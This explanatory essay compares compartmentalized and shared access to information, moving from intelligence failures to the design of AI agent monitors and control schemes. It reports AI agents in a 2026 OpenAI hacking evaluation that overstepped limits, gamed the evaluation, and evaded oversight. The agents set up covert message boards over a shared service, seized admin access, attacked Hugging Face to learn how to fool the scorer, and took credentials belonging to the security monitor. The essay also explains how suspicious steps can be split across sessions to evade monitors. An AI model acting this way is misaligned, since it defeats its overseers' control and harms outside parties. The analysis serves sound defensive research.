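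The analyst had misunderstood the rules. The commission found that the agent could have looked for Mihdhar as part of the Cole case, and that the National Security Agency had already approved sharing its information with the agent. Instead, the New York office assigned the search to another agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. Headquarters had marked the request as routine, which gave him thirty days. He checked Marriott hotels in New York because Mihdhar had named one when entering the country. On September 11, he asked the Los Angeles office for help with hotel and airline records there.

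So a restriction can lead people to withhold far more information than it requires. People who don't fully understand a complicated rule tend to do what won't get them into trouble, and for an FBI employee in 2001 that meant withholding the information. The commission observed that officials could face punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. A leak also tends to come to light eventually, whereas a missed connection usually goes unnoticed unless it ends in a disaster that people investigate.

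Abolishing the wall, though, would have removed a protection against unjustified searches. Clearer rules might have been enough to let the Cole agent join the search.

### From need-to-know to need-to-share

The 9/11 Commission objected to need-to-know because the rule assumes that officials can predict who will use a piece of information. It wanted agencies to adopt a culture of need-to-share and build a network for sharing information. Each intelligence report would separate what the government had learned from how it had learned it, so that many more people could read the first part while the second part stayed restricted. A reader who needed the second part could request it, and the network would record the request.

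This would have partly answered the strongest argument for narrow access. The Soviet Union was able to execute the ten sources because Aldrich Ames could find out who they were, and most readers of a report don't need to know who its source is. But the content can also reveal the source. If only three people attended a meeting, an accurate account of it narrows the search for the informant to those three.

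The CIA Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* also concluded that officers would have understood the summer's threat reports better if they could have seen and analyzed everything the government had. The Justice Department Inspector General made more practical recommendations, including clear duties for FBI employees stationed at the CIA, and computers and workspaces that could handle highly classified material. Before the attacks, an FBI squad of up to 25 people in New York had shared one or two secure telephones. Agencies widened access in the following years, and the cables that Chelsea Manning copied were on a network that had grown partly as a result.

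### When secrecy hides a danger

In *Los Alamos from Below* (1976), the physicist Richard Feynman describes Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that separated uranium for the first atomic bombs. The Army wanted to keep information about the bomb at Los Alamos. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium, but not how the bomb worked, and most of the workers had no idea what they were making.

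The plant kept getting its measurements of the uranium wrong, and eventually the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting to find out why. There he saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, which was uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way. They did, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required, and knew the plant would never have that much in one place. It didn't know that water slows neutrons, which makes them much better at splitting uranium atoms. According to Feynman, a hundredth as much uranium might be enough to start a chain reaction in water. The radiation could have killed the people nearby, although there would have been no atomic explosion. In Feynman's telling, the Army's first reaction was that it should never have let any information reach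 Oak Ridge, because now everyone was upset.

After his group and another had calculated how much uranium the plant could safely keep together, Feynman then went to Oak Ridge. Segrè had noticed many boxes of uranium in one room, and Feynman found more on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through walls, so the two stockpiles had to count as one. Oppenheimer had told Feynman that if the Army objected to his explaining this, he should say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there understood the danger. Feynman argued that they could not reliably follow safety rules without knowing the reasons for them, and the Army let him explain.

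Feynman told this story to entertain an audience some thirty years later and may have embellished it, although the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge. The story is useful because nobody sent Segrè to look for a danger. Had the Army asked, Los Alamos could honestly have said that none of its physicists needed to know how Oak Ridge moved its liquids.

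In the Ana Montes case, by contrast, investigators guarded a clue about a spy too closely. Montes, a leading Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), spied for Cuba from 1985 until her arrest in September 2001. In 1996 a colleague reported his suspicions of her. Scott Carmichael, a DIA investigator, interviewed her but found too little to pursue.

A few years later, the FBI was looking for an unidentified American who was passing secrets to Cuba. It knew the person had traveled to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay in the summer of 1996 and had access to a particular computer system. Those clues meant little to the FBI, but DIA staff used the system and had records of their colleagues' trips. The FBI had been searching for about two years when Carmichael heard about the clues in 2000. He looked up who had gone to Guantánamo then and recognized Montes's name.

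The FBI had reason to be cautious, since Robert Hanssen had learned of its hunt for a Russian spy by browsing the case database. If the FBI had sent the clues to everyone at the DIA who worked on Cuba, Montes would have received them. The case supports telling one investigator at each agency much earlier, which is wider access than the FBI allowed but much narrower than a general release.

### How signs add up

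Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand cases a company might look into is a real problem, so the odds that any given case is real are 1 to 999. Suppose also that each warning sign is four times as likely to appear in a real case as in a harmless one. If the signs are independent, each one multiplies the odds by four, so after *k* signs the odds are 4ᵏ to 999.

With one sign, the probability of a real problem is about 0.4%, so an agent can sensibly ignore it. Two signs raise the probability to 1.6%, three to 6% and four to 20%. With five, the odds are 1,024 to 999, or about 51%. A company that investigated every sign separately would need about 250 investigations to find one real problem. If it investigated only cases with five signs, about half would be real, but it could do this only if someone were able to see all five.

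The result depends heavily on the signs being independent. If five agents report the same strange email, the company has only one sign, and the probability is still 0.4%. Copies of one AI model may also make the same mistake for the same reason, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. The result also depends heavily on the strength of each sign. If each sign is only twice as likely in a real case as otherwise, five of them give a probability of about 3%, whereas if each is ten times as likely, three are enough to reach 50%.

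The probability also depends on how many signs could have appeared but didn't. Suppose the company looked in ten places and found signs in five. If a sign turns up in 8% of real cases and 2% of harmless ones, the five empty places lower the probability only from 51% to about 43%. But if the figures are 80% and 20%, an empty place is as informative as a sign, so the five empty places cancel out the five signs and the probability falls back to one in a thousand. Someone who collects only the suspicious reports will therefore overestimate the danger, and needs access to the unsuspicious ones as well to avoid this.

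Now suppose the company divides its information into *n* equal compartments, and *k* signs fall among them at random. The first can fall anywhere. Each of the others has a 1 in *n* chance of landing in the same compartment, so the chance that all *k* land together is *n*^(1−*k*). An insider who can read one compartment exposes 1/*n* of the secrets. The table gives the results for three signs.

| Compartments | Secrets that one insider exposes | Chance that all three signs fall together |
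|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |

Going from two compartments to ten cuts the damage an insider can do to a fifth, but makes it 25 times less likely that anyone has all three signs. The drop is larger when there are more signs. With ten compartments, five signs would all fall into the same one only once in 10,000 times.

Real organizations usually divide information by subject, so related signs end up in the same compartment more often than they would by chance, which makes problems easier to detect. But an intelligent opponent can deliberately spread the signs across compartments. A thief who knows that one team handles suppliers and another handles staff accounts can make sure that neither team sees more than one step of the theft.

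A company also can't use the table to decide how many compartments to have, because the two percentages measure different things. A tenth of the secrets might include the only list that matters. Leaks may be much more common than plots that leave signs in several places, or much rarer. The last column gives only the chance that someone has all three signs, and someone can have signs without noticing them, as with the analyst who printed Williams's memo, who had two.

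### What isolated agents would miss

An AI agent that starts each session without notes remembers nothing from earlier sessions. People are rarely compartmentalized in this way. An employee who did something questionable on Monday will usually remember it on Friday, and the person at the next desk may too. Suppose an agent with access to a company's servers turns off a log in one session, creates a new account in another, and gives that account wider permissions in a third. An engineer might have an innocent reason to do any one of these. If the three steps fall at random among thirty sessions, the chance that one session contains all three is 1 in 900.

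This can happen even if no agent plans across sessions. If a model slightly prefers wider permissions, separate copies may each take a small step toward getting them without communicating. A person misusing the agents can also divide the steps on purpose, for example by asking a different agent to make each suspicious payment.

Many agents may also meet the same small oddity. For example, in 2024, before agents were common, a software engineer named Andres Freund discovered a backdoor that someone had hidden in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program. He was testing a database when he noticed that logging in to his test machines took about half a second too long. He also remembered some odd error messages from a few weeks earlier. Neither had much to do with his task, but he followed them into code that other people maintained, which he could do because the code was public. Others running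 the same version could have noticed the delay, but it was too small for most people to care about.

An agent in Freund's position might record that the login succeeded and carry on with the test. If two hundred agents did the same, and each could see that the others had met the same delay, at least one of them might conclude that the delay wasn't a random fault. The two hundred reports would show that there was a common cause to look for, but they wouldn't be independent evidence of an attack, since a clumsy but harmless update would slow down everyone's logins too.

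Sometimes the problem is the purpose of the work, which no worker can see from a single task. One agent might be asked to list the computers on a network, a second to test whether passwords still work, and a third to sort files by how valuable they are. Both a company checking its own security and a thief might want all three done. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model for espionage, partly by breaking the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A model that sees only one such task can't tell that it should refuse. Honest companies face a milder form of this problem, much as Oak Ridge did. An agent that deletes old files to save money may not know that another agent needs them for a safety inspection.

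Letting agents read one another's work would bring back the risks of leaks and planted instructions, but a company can let an agent read more without letting it do more. The invoice agent could learn that an employee on leave had asked for a password reset without gaining any power over staff accounts. The commission's idea of separating content from sources might also work for agents. They could share short notices in a fixed format, such as "supplier changed bank details", with no account numbers and no room for an attacker's instructions. But whoever designs the format has to decide in advance which details other agents will need, as the CIA's editors did when they left out Khallad's name.

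## The case for isolated workers under a monitor with a wide view

The arguments for narrow access and for wide access largely concern different roles. Narrow access limits the people and agents who do the work, since any of them might go wrong. Wide access helps whoever is in a position to connect the warning signs, who doesn't have to do any of the work. In the company with ten agents, the invoice agent doesn't need to see the password reset, as long as a separate monitor sees both the reset and the changed bank details.

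The company could therefore keep its workers in compartments and add a monitor that can read all ten records but cannot pay invoices, reset passwords or change code.

Giving one monitor a wide view means that its failure would expose everything. Aldrich Ames's job reviewing every Soviet case created the same risk. Advocates reply that a company can guard one monitor better than ten, particularly if that monitor has no other duties and no contact with the outside world.

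### Finding a record without reading it

After September 11, US agencies tried several ways to let people connect information without opening every file to everyone. One let analysts find out that a record existed before anyone decided whether those analysts could read it.

The Markle Foundation's *Creating a Trusted Network for Homeland Security* (2003) proposed a network of directories that would work like a library catalog. An analyst could look up a person, place or method and learn which other agency had information about it and whom to ask. The record would stay with the agency that collected it. An FBI agent who looked up Khalid al-Mihdhar could have learned that the CIA had a file on him, even without access to the file.

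The Markle Foundation rejected giving everyone access to all the information, which it thought would threaten civil liberties, make leaks more likely and overwhelm analysts with irrelevant material. It also wanted a tamper-resistant log of who had looked at what, and software that would compare new records with watch lists without waiting for an analyst to ask. The Markle Foundation (2004) argued that agencies could build the directories quickly, before settling how to share the documents, and noted that the 9/11 Commission had embraced its plan.

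The plan supports only part of the case for a monitor. The screening software resembles a monitor, but the foundation opposed sending all the information to a central office because it expected a central copy to go out of date and to separate the information from the local people who understood it.

Progress was slow. Three years later, the foundation judged that trusted sharing was still "more of an aspiration than a reality," as quoted in ASIS International's *A Plan for Sharing* (2006).

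In January 2009 Mike McConnell, the outgoing Director of National Intelligence, made discovery official policy in Intelligence Community Directive 501. Nextgov's *DNI releases new information-sharing policy* (2009) reports that agencies became "stewards" of their information, responsible for providing it to others. Employees were also responsible for finding out whether other agencies had relevant information and requesting it. Senior officials could exempt records from discovery if disclosure might compromise sources or methods.

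The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009) describes how an analyst requested a record after discovering it. The analyst wrote to the record's steward and described their own role and mission. Analysts had previously had to prove their need in advance, but the steward now had to accept this description as proof of a need-to-know unless there was specific information to the contrary. A steward who refused had ten business days to explain why in writing, and had to show either that the risk significantly outweighed the analyst's need or that the law prevented disclosure.

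Each agency also had a review board with a few senior members who were cleared for all information unless the director restricted them. Their access normally included records that were exempt from discovery. They settled disputes and could request a record for a colleague who couldn't have known it existed. These boards are a close precedent for isolated workers under a wide monitor, because the analysts stayed in their compartments while board members outside the analysis could see across them. But with so few members, the boards could read only a tiny fraction of what their clearances allowed.

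The process could also be slow. A dispute that used up every deadline would take 40 business days, or eight weeks, to reach the director, who had no deadline. In 2001 the FBI found the cable about Nawaf al-Hazmi's flight only three weeks before the attacks. Analysts could ask for a faster decision if lives were at risk, but an analyst with a single weak sign might not be able to show that they were.

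Discovery has two other weaknesses. An analyst has to think to search for a record, and nobody in Minneapolis had a reason to search for a memo from Phoenix about flight schools. Also, a listing can reveal a secret even if it shows only a record's title. If Robert Hanssen had found just the title of the FBI's file on its hunt for a Russian spy, he would still have learned that the FBI was looking for one. Agencies therefore have to hide some of their most important records from discovery, and those may be the records that someone else most needs to find.

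ODNI's *The Intelligence Community Data Management Lexicon* (2022) still gives authorized employees "discovery rights" to information from every intelligence agency. It also retires the term "data owner", on the ground that data belongs to the whole intelligence community. The lexicon shows that officials kept the policy, but not how many threats it helped them find.

### A-Space and portfolios

ODNI opened A-Space in September 2008 as a classified website, similar to Facebook, where analysts from all sixteen intelligence agencies could post documents and ask each other questions. It could carry compartmented material that the agencies' other shared sites could not. Michael Wertheimer, an official who worked on the project, called it a "counter-intelligence nightmare" because one disloyal user might learn so much. The plan was to watch for unusual searches, so A-Space combined wide access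 for workers with a monitor over them.

Dixon (2009) interviewed twenty A-Space users at the Defense Intelligence Agency in the spring of 2009 for *How A-Space is Shaping Analysts' Work*. By then, more than 10,000 analysts had registered for A-Space. The twenty users valued it most for finding people in other agencies who worked on the same subject. One question drew 33 replies from 16 organizations. Analysts also posted documents that they had previously kept on their own drives, where hardly anyone else could find them.

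Analysts rarely used A-Space to write reports together or to get other offices to approve them. One analyst said people had opened a draft 156 times but only six had replied. Dixon asked people about their experience and did not test whether A-Space improved their analysis or exposed a threat they would otherwise have missed.

Treverton (2016), in *New Tools for Collaboration*, reached a similar conclusion after A-Space had become i-Space. Many early users had hoped i-Space would transform how agencies produced intelligence, but it didn't. It was still more useful for finding colleagues than for working with them. Analysts often used shared tools to find an expert and then continued the conversation privately. Treverton distributed some of his surveys through the tools, so enthusiasts were probably overrepresented, which makes the disappointing result more credible.

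If analysts mainly wanted to know who else was working on a problem, a directory could have given them much of the benefit with far less exposure. But we can't tell from the two studies whether it would have, because analysts might have trusted someone they found in a directory less than someone whose posts they had read.

A portfolio widens access for a few people at a time by grouping compartmented programs on one subject and listing the people who may read all of them. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Portfolio Management*, issued in December 2017, allows a portfolio when compartments prevent people from combining the intelligence they need. A senior official proposes the portfolio, then writes a file that lists the programs, the number of places for each agency and the conditions for closing the portfolio. After a review, the head of a separate oversight committee approves or rejects the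 portfolio. Officials review each portfolio annually and close it when it has served its purpose.

FAS's *IC “Portfolios” Overcome Compartmentalization of Intelligence* (2018) describes this as, in effect, a reversal of compartmentalization. The reversal is limited because everyone outside the portfolio stays in their own compartment. If a secret leaked, the list of members would help investigators. The CIA's tally of what Edward Lee Howard had known helped in the same way.

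But portfolio members usually analyze intelligence themselves, which makes them more like workers with a wide view than monitors. One of them could do what Ames did, though only within one subject. Portfolio leaders report successes and problems each year to a review group inside the government, so outsiders can't judge whether portfolios have caught anything that the separate compartments missed.

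### No reading up, no writing down

In 1973 David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation wrote a set of rules for military computers that held secrets at several levels. A program may not read anything above its own level ("no reading up") or write to anything below that level ("no writing down").

The second rule guards against programs that misuse their user's access. A general with top secret clearance can read a top secret plan, and the Air Force trusts the general not to copy it into a public file. But a program the general runs has the same access, and someone may have hidden instructions in it to make that copy. The rule prevents the copy without anyone having to inspect the program. An AI agent that has read a malicious web page poses the same danger, since it has legitimate access and instructions from someone else.

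The rules also cover compartments. Each file and program has a label with a level and a set of compartments. Label *A* "dominates" label *B* if *A*'s level is at least as high as *B*'s and *A*'s compartments include all of *B*'s. A program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's, and may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's.

Suppose the invoice agent has the label {payments} and the staff agent has the label {accounts}. Neither set includes the other, so neither agent can read the other's records or write to them. A monitor with the label {payments, accounts} dominates both, so it can read everything the agents write, and both can send records up to it.

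The monitor can't send anything back, because that would be writing down. This protects the compartments, but it also means the monitor can't warn anyone inside them. Bell and LaPadula allowed for "trusted" programs that could break the second rule once someone had shown that they wouldn't leak secrets. In the company, such a program could sit between the monitor and the agents and pass on only alerts from a fixed list, such as "stop work" or "ask a person to confirm this payment".

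A short list of allowed alerts limits how much a corrupted monitor could leak. If there are 16 possible alerts, each one carries at most four bits of information, since 2⁴ is 16. A character of text typically takes eight bits, so a monitor would need two alerts per character to leak a password through its choice of alerts. The company would also have to limit how many alerts the monitor can send and control when they are sent, because timing can also carry information.

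The Bell-LaPadula rules protect secrets, but they let a hijacked worker send any text up to the monitor, including instructions meant to manipulate it. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, proposed rules that restrict the opposite flows: a trustworthy program should not read less trustworthy material, and an untrustworthy program should not write to a more trustworthy one. A monitor can't follow Biba's rules in full, because its job is to read untrustworthy material. Its designers can only limit the consequences if it is misled by what it reads, which is a strong reason to give it no tools except the list of alerts.

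### What a monitor adds to the exposure

As an illustration, suppose each of the company's ten workers has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, failures are independent, and a compromised agent exposes everything it can read.

Suppose each of a company's ten workers has an independent 1% chance of failing, and a failure exposes everything that worker can read. If all ten can read everything, one failure exposes all the company's secrets. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, so the expected exposure is 9.6% of the secrets. If each worker can read only its own tenth, the expected exposure is 10 × 1% × 1/10, or 1%.

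Now the company adds a monitor that reads everything and has a 0.1% chance of being compromised. The expected exposure rises to about 1.1%, with 0.1% from the monitor and almost all of the original 1% from the workers. The last column of the table uses the earlier example, in which three warning signs fall at random among ten compartments.

| Arrangement | Expected exposure | Chance of losing everything | Chance that one reader has all three signs |
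|---|---|---|---|
| Ten workers who read everything | 9.6% | 9.6% | 100% |
| Ten compartments | 1% | Practically zero | 1% |
| Ten compartments and a monitor | 1.1% | 0.1% | 100% |

The strongest argument for this arrangement is that it adds a tenth of a percentage point of exposure and lets one reader see all three signs, as long as the monitor considers the sessions together. The monitor's chance of compromise would have to reach about 8.6% before the expected exposure matched that of ten workers who can read everything.

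A monitor has one disadvantage that the average doesn't show. It gives the company a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything at once, whereas without a monitor the company would lose everything only if all ten workers failed. A company whose secrets include one list of informants, or one set of master passwords, might reasonably decide against a monitor for that reason.

The assumption of independence matters even more. If all the workers are copies of one model and always fail together, there is a 1% chance that everything leaks, with or without compartments, so the compartments don't reduce the expected exposure. The monitor's failures may also depend on the workers'. Suppose that each time a worker is hijacked, the hostile text in its transcript has a 10% chance of hijacking the monitor too. The expected exposure then rises from 1.1% to about 2%, which is still far below 9.6% but about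 twice the exposure with compartments and no monitor.

The example counts only information that agents expose. It leaves out what they might do with their tools and the benefit of the monitor catching a compromised worker early.

### Reading each session in full

The simplest AI monitor reads one session from beginning to end. In March 2026, OpenAI described such a system for the programming agents its staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most capable models, and it could read everything the agent had seen and done, along with the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI sent more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes, and had several different monitors, including older models, check each session.

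OpenAI's monitoring system covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. It found agents that had encoded commands to get around monitors, called other copies of themselves to escape a restriction, and tried to upload files to the public internet. One agent that had received hundreds of messages asking for the time started replying with instructions to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this was extreme confusion, not a serious attack. A monitor that saw only the last message could hardly have told the difference, which is an argument for giving monitors the full session.

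OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything its employees had reported independently, and more. That is encouraging, but the comparison can't reveal problems that both the employees and the monitor missed. The company had not found any deliberate sabotage.

The missing 0.1% came mainly from custom setups and from agents running on individual computers. That is a thousand sessions in every million, and a person who wanted to misuse an agent would have good reason to choose one of them. OpenAI changed its safeguards after an incident in July 2026.

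Full coverage also requires control over all the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent from those in which agents from several organizations interact. A company can read its own invoice agent's session, but normally not that of the supplier's agent that sent the invoice.

This kind of monitor works well when all the evidence is in one session. It would probably miss the agent that turned off a log, created an account and widened its permissions in three separate sessions.

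### Summaries of summaries

A company with thousands of sessions usually can't fit all of them into one model's context. Anthropic described one solution in 2025, for monitoring how customers used a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The system summarizes each interaction, then summarizes many of those summaries together. Human reviewers can read the result and investigate anything that seems wrong. This can reveal harm that is visible only across many interactions. For example, clicking on one advertisement is harmless, but an account that clicks on thousands is probably committing fraud.

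Suppose a company has 1,000 sessions of 20,000 words each, or 20 million words. The monitor summarizes each session in 200 words, divides the summaries into 20 groups of 50, and reduces each group to 500 words. The final 10,000 words fit easily into one context, but they are one two-thousandth of the original length.

A summarizer keeps details that look important, and a single warning sign usually doesn't. If a minor detail has a 50% chance of surviving each of the two steps, one sign reaches the final summary 25% of the time, and three independent signs all reach it only 1.6% of the time. That is little better than the 1% for ten compartments with no monitor. If each step keeps 90% of such details, the chance that all three signs reach the final summary rises to 53%.

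Summaries therefore work best for problems that repeat. At least some of a thousand clicks are likely to show up in the summaries, but the script that copies the customer list appears only once and may be left out. Designers can reduce this risk by telling the summarizer to keep certain details, such as every new account and every change to a log, but they have to know in advance which details matter. They can also attach a reference to the original session, so that a suspicious monitor can read it in full. The Markle Foundation's directory uses the same idea.

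### Grouping similar sessions

Sometimes the sessions contain customers' private conversations, and the organization doesn't want the monitor's operators to read them. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, looks for patterns across conversations without operators reading them.

Clio first uses a model to write a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups conversations with similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. Clio discards groups that are too small, because a summary of one or two people's conversations might identify them. It arranges the rest under broader headings, so an analyst can browse what people use Claude for without opening a conversation. In a test on artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

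Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts using similar prompts to write spam for search engines. Each conversation on its own might have looked like ordinary writing help. For safety investigations, a small number of authorized staff can trace a group of conversations back to the accounts behind it, so here too the organization learns that a pattern exists before anyone reads the conversations.

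Clio's privacy protection also limits what it can detect. Clio drops small groups, so a plot that involves three sessions may be dropped with them. Even without a minimum group size, grouping by similarity would probably not connect the changed bank details, the password reset and the script, because the three have nothing in common except the thief. Clustering is good at finding many people doing the same thing, but the situation in August 2001 was closer to one person doing several different things, which clustering is poorly suited to find.

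### Adding up weak suspicions

A monitor can instead give every session a suspicion score and pass on only the scores. Most systems raise an alarm when one session's score crosses a threshold and ignore lower scores. A cross-session monitor can combine these lower scores.

In the earlier example, one sign meant a 0.4% chance of a real problem, and four independent signs meant 20%. A company that investigates at 20% would investigate four sessions with one sign each if it combined their scores, but would ignore them if it scored each session separately. To combine them, the monitor needs only the four scores and a reason to think they belong together, not the transcripts.

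That reason is hard to find. If the monitor adds up scores for each agent, it will miss a theft in which four agents each take one step. It could also add them up by customer, file or the address to which data goes, but a careful thief could use a different customer, file or address each time. If it adds up all the scores, those from harmless but unusual actions on a busy day will eventually cross any threshold, and the company will get more false alarms than it can handle.

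In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested a safeguard against a model that spreads its misconduct over many tasks. An untrusted model wrote programs, and researchers playing its part as an attacker tried to hide backdoors in some of them without any single program providing overwhelming evidence of hostility. A controller repeatedly updated its estimate of how likely the model was to be hostile, based on the model's earlier work, and applied stricter safeguards to later tasks as that estimate rose. For the same amount of useful work, this reduced the number of backdoors by 80% compared with methods that did not adapt.

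The result is good evidence that weak signs are worth keeping. But all the programs were known to come from the same model, so the controller didn't have to work out which signs belonged together. Working that out may be the hardest part in a company where any of several agents, employees or outsiders could be responsible.

### A way for workers to report

All these monitors depend on someone other than the worker noticing that a session is odd. An isolated worker could also have a way to report something itself. The invoice agent can't see what the staff agent is doing, but it could tell the monitor that a supplier has changed its bank details and that the request came at an unusual time.

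The channel can be narrow. A report might contain a category from a fixed list, a reference to the record, and the worker's rating of how unusual the record is. The monitor can then open the record if it has other reports about the same supplier. But an honest worker can't describe something that fits no category, which is also a limitation of short notices between agents.

The manager who is splitting payments to avoid an audit shouldn't receive the invoice agent's reports. They might even show him which payments look suspicious. The company would have to send the reports to someone outside his department, much as the intelligence agencies' review boards were separate from the officials who controlled the records. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had given some instances of Claude inside the company a way to raise concerns directly, including about Anthropic's conduct.

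A worker's report adds most when privacy rules or cost prevent the monitor from reading whole sessions. It adds little if the worker's context is too narrow to show that something is odd, or if an attacker has hijacked the worker.

### Labels that follow the information

The last design controls where information can go instead of looking for suspicious behavior. Software labels each piece of information, and the label stays attached as agents copy, combine or pass on the information. Before an agent acts, the software checks whether the labels permit the action.

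Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described a system of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, extracts facts from emails, web pages and other material that an attacker might have written. The software that runs the program records where each fact came from and who may receive it.

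Suppose a user asks the system to send a colleague the report mentioned in some meeting notes, and an attacker has added an instruction to the notes to send the customer list to a stranger. The model that wrote the program never saw the notes, so the instruction can't add a step. If the attacker instead replaces the colleague's address, the program will try to send the report to the wrong person. The software can block this because the report's label doesn't list the new address as a permitted recipient.

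On a standard benchmark for prompt injection defenses, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an undefended system completed 84%. Microsoft's FIDES, from the same year, also tracks how secret and how trustworthy each piece of information is. It can keep an untrusted web page in a sealed variable, which the agent can pass to another tool without reading the page.

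Labels don't require a model to judge anyone's intentions, and they work on the first attempt, before there is a pattern to detect. But someone has to write the rules, and the software will allow anything the rules permit. If a thief persuades a company to change a supplier's bank details through the proper form, the later payment goes to an approved account and breaks no rule. Labels also tend to accumulate. A document that draws on five compartments carries all five restrictions, and in time hardly any worker may be able to open the most useful documents.

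Labels can also help a monitor check whether its warning signs are independent. In its proposal for a log, the Markle Foundation argued that if a network recorded which analyses relied on which facts, officials could trace every conclusion that depended on a mistake. During the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, for example, an early report linked the shootings to a white truck, and police spent time on an unrelated vehicle. A monitor could use the same record to trace five agents' reports back to a single email.

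## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. It already had monitors that could read an agent's reasoning. Several groups of its staff came across parts of the problem during the eight weeks before the company understood it. Advocates of all three positions can find support in the case.

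### One shared service

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its evaluation, ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer. Most of the agents that caused trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

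The agents still had to install software, which OpenAI let them do through Artifactory, a service that stores software packages. OpenAI gave many of them the same login. Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the nonprofit evaluator METR wrote after OpenAI invited it to investigate. An agent could see that others were installing packages and could leave files for them to find. The shared login therefore let agents send each other messages, even though OpenAI had given them separate contexts.

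The first known message dates from May 12, during a training run. An agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory.

### What staff saw before the attack

Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board. The team also saw cases of what OpenAI calls "disallowed internet access". It therefore knew two of the most important facts about the attack six weeks before the attack began.

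On June 27, a security tool alerted responders that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. They traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but the nature of the test may help explain the decision. A network scan is strong evidence of trouble when it comes from an agent that pays invoices, but much weaker evidence when it comes from an agent told to hack, because harmless sessions will contain scans too. The message board was more unusual than the scan, since nothing in the test called for one.

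By then agents had held administrator access to Artifactory for about a day. They used it so heavily over the following week that the service crashed late on July 4. The next day, responders found an account that no employee had created, along with other evidence that someone had taken control. They took the service offline, canceled the agents' login and rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board.

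The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realize that agents had been writing to each other, or why it mattered. They treated the crash as a break-in through faulty software and fixed the software. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

Someone who had all three observations in July might have drawn a different conclusion. Agents had left messages during training runs in May and during evaluations in June, so the habit didn't depend on one test. Repairing Artifactory would remove the route they had used, but not whatever led them to look for one. Nobody needed the earlier observations to see that something was wrong, because the service had already crashed and had an intruder's account on it.

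### Twelve hundred agents

By July 8 the agents had a new message board, this time made from folder names. They ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication, and thinks this probably made Artifactory a more obvious place to try it. Erasing the old messages did not remove what the model had learned in training, and neither does starting each session with an empty context.

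METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 of them had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's figures for what the messages were about are rougher because its investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading.

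The agents were trying to pass a test that some of them could not pass honestly, and no outsider had hijacked them. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. A company that could monitor only some of its sessions might have done well to start with the agents working on those tasks.

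According to METR, the agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the strings were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

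On July 10, an agent found 14 login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public and shared them on the board. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

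On July 19, shortly after noon UTC, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory. Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. The case for a separate monitor depends on workers being unable to tamper with it, and these agents had at least obtained some of its credentials.

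Responders connected the two cases on July 20. They found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its records. OpenAI told the public the following day.

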